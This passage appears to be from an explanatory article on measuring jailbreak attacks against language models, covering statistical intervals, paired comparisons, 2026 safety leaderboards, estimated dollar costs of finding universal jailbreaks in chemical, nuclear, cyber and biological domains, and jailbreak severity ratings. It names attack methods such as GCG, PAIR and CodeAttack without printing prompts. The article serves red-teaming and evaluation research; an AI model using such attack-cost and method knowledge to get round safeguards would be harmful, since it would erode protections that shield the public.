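Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.64 and n = 50, the interval is about 50% to 76%. It is 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok's 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 variants, and 0% to 0.4% for Claude's zero in 1,000.

The formula assumes that the requests are a random sample of those the claim covers. Near-duplicate requests, which are common in AdvBench, make the real uncertainty larger than the formula's estimate.

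Suppose attack A breaks 32 of 50 requests and attack B breaks 25. If each attack were tested on its own random sample of requests, the 95% interval for the 14-point gap would run from about −5 to +33 points. If both attacks are tested on the same requests, researchers can make a paired comparison, which uses only the requests where the results differ. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise.

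| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 24 | 15 |
| Only A succeeds | 8 | 17 |
| Only B succeeds | 1 | 10 |
| Neither succeeds | 17 | 8 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if the attacks are equally good | 4% | 25% |

The first case is fairly good evidence that A is better, and the second is weak evidence, although the success rates are identical. A reader needs the result for each request to tell the two cases apart. A table of eight attacks also has 28 possible pairs, so one or two pairs would probably differ significantly at the 5% level even if all eight attacks were equally good.

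A paired comparison still doesn't account for variation between runs of the same attack. PAIR would write different prompts on a second run, and the target might give different replies. If each of 50 requests had a 64% chance of success on every run, the overall success rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If 32 requests always succeeded and 18 never did, it wouldn't vary at all. One run can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to repeat the whole attack, including its search, and report how much the success rate varies.

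The test date also matters for commercial models. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models on 542 hazardous and harmless biology prompts. Most models' scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering 57%. Two attacks tested on that model a month apart might have faced different safeguards.

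### Is this standard too strict?

Few attacks can run under identical conditions. GCG needs gradients and PAIR needs an attacker model, so requiring matching settings would rule out most of the comparisons people care about.

Chouldechova and colleagues, however, argue that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two success rates. They give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which takes different tests in English and French but one definition of toxicity. For GCG and PAIR, the common question could be how many requests each can get a model to comply with using ten dollars' worth of computation. The procedure for using that budget could then differ between the two attacks.

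A mismatch can even strengthen a conclusion if it favours the attack that did worse. In tests by He and colleagues, CodeAttack beat TAP with less than a tenth as many responses, so a larger budget can't explain CodeAttack's better result.

A ranking of attacks can be right even when every success rate in it is wrong, if the judge's error rates are the same for every attack or the gaps between success rates are much larger than the judge's errors could produce. Researchers have to check that one of these conditions holds.

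A defender may also care only about the strongest known attack, since a real attacker would choose it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) aims to find such attacks and doesn't need a success rate.

Checking only whether an attack exists doesn't help much to compare models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke every leading system it tested. The systems differed in the effort required, which for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

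The best result also depends on how many attacks researchers tried. Suppose 30 attacks all have a true success rate of 50%, and researchers test each on 50 requests. The best of the 30 will score about 64% on average, just by luck. To remove this advantage, the success rate of a "strongest attack" should come from new requests that weren't used to choose it.

### Ranking models in 2026

Three public rankings from 2026 compare targets rather than attacks, so each has to use a fixed attacker and budget. A dash means the setting has no confirmed value.

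| Ranking | Attacker | Budget | Judge | What remains private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard | Random and expert combinations of known techniques, with no adaptation | 1,500 variants, first tried on 8 requests per domain | GPT-5.4-mini, with three scores | Details of successful jailbreaks |
| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker | Single-turn and multi-turn attacks, with competitions as a source | One attempt | Not named on the front page | Benchmark items |
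| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Common adversarial techniques, in one of five evaluations | — | — | — |

FAR.AI's measure is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries each variant on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on 103. That number gives an 80% chance of confirming a variant that works 85% of the time, while accepting one that works exactly 75% of the time in only 5% of cases. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

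cost = c × [ 8 + s × (103 − 8) ] × (N / W) × R

c is the price of one attempt and s is the average chance that a variant survives the first test. N is the number of variants and W is the expected number that pass both tests, so N / W is how many the attacker has to try on average. R is 1 if the successful variants use different techniques and grows as they become near-copies of each other.

Suppose an attempt costs one cent, 10% of variants survive the first test, one in 50 passes both tests and R is 2. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per variant on average, so the total cost is $0.01 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $17.50.

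The table shows the estimates for this attacker, and for a "blind" one who runs the full test on every variant.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
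| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are at "over $14,200" in every domain, so the measure can't rank them against each other.

The headline figures are lower, at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they divide the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts Grok's cyber figure at $24, compared with $206 in the table. It also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither the random nor the expert variants produced a universal jailbreak in biology.

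When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions in their formula, Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest model to break and Gemini the next cheapest. But these checks all reuse the same attacks and verdicts, so they can't show whether another toolkit would give the same order. The expert variants are better evidence for the order, since 385 of the 500 (77%) were universal against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini. Those rates were up from 6.3% and 1.8%, which shows how much the attacker's skill matters.

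Timm and colleagues describe $14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. But the formula gives an average cost, so some attackers will spend less. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 variants is compatible with a true rate of 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding at least one in the first 100 variants.

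Some jailbreaks in biology may also have gone uncounted, because the judge missed a third of the successes there. If it missed that share for every variant, a variant that always worked would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the 75% bar. Ten expert variants did clear the bar in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, the biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are weaker evidence of good safeguards than the dollar figure suggests.

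Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. For chemical weapons, the figure is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%. We can't conclude that either model has weaker safeguards for biology than for chemistry, because the biology attacks or requests may be stronger.

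A one-attempt success rate avoids unequal budgets, but it doesn't show what a persistent attacker could do. If each model's attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 51% against GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and 95% against Gemini's. If the successes all came from a few requests, more attempts would add much less.

A competition's per-attempt success rate depends on who entered, because the chance of a break can vary widely between people. In November 2026, 4,508 people in Gray Swan's competition sent 5.7 million messages to the models, and 2.8% of the messages caused a break. If every message had that chance, someone who sent 100 would have only a 6% chance of never causing a break. Yet 74% of the participants never caused one, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 each. Some of those who failed may have sent only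 a few messages, but skill probably explains much of the difference.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the third ranking on December 1. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving refusals more weight, so it isn't a jailbreak success rate. If the score were a simple weighted average with two thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 83%, the same as a model that refused 85% and answered 80%. Someone worried about jailbreaks would want to see the refusal rate under attack separately.

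Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This makes sense for comparing what a motivated person could get from each model, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the classifiers out. But the scores would be a poor guide to which developer trains its models to refuse more reliably, because some refusals on commercial services may come from a classifier rather than the model.

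### Rating a single jailbreak

A success rate gives every request the same weight, so it can't distinguish a jailbreak that produces rude poems from one that helps someone build a weapon. Developers and outside researchers often disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Gleave and co-authors complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and set their own timelines for fixes.

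The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a shared rating for jailbreaks. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the rating is based on the capability an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. It is modelled on CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws. Anthropic has also published an early draft of a severity framework developed with partner organisations.

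A rating like this could help a company decide what to fix first, but someone still has to measure the scope and the ease of use. FAR.AI's 75% threshold is one way to define a broad scope, and its results depend on the requests and the judge, as any success rate does.

### What a report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the estimand, checking that the requests are really harmful and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack. The experiments on attacker models, budgets and target settings add several more items. At a minimum, a reader needs the following for both sides of a comparison:

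1. The claim itself, including what kind of attacker it concerns.
2. The requests, how the researchers chose them, and the result for each one, both under attack and with the same number of plain tries.
3. The target's exact version, the test dates, the system prompt, the chat template, the sampling settings, the length limit and any filters.
4. The version of the attack's code, its settings, the attacker model and the in-loop judge.
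5. The maximum and average numbers of target responses and other model calls, the rule for combining attempts, and the treatment of crashes and unusable prompts.
6. The definition of success, the final judge with its instructions, and its error rates on human-labelled responses from each attack and target.
7. The number of complete runs and the spread between them.

Researchers can report nearly all of this without publishing a working attack. They may have to keep the harmful responses, the attack prompts and sometimes the requests private. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to governments, developers and established security researchers on request. An outside group with that kind of access could rescore the responses or rerun the attacks. Other readers can still check whether both sides of a comparison had the same budget and the same judge, which is enough to catch a case like the comparison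 of 392 responses with a single response.
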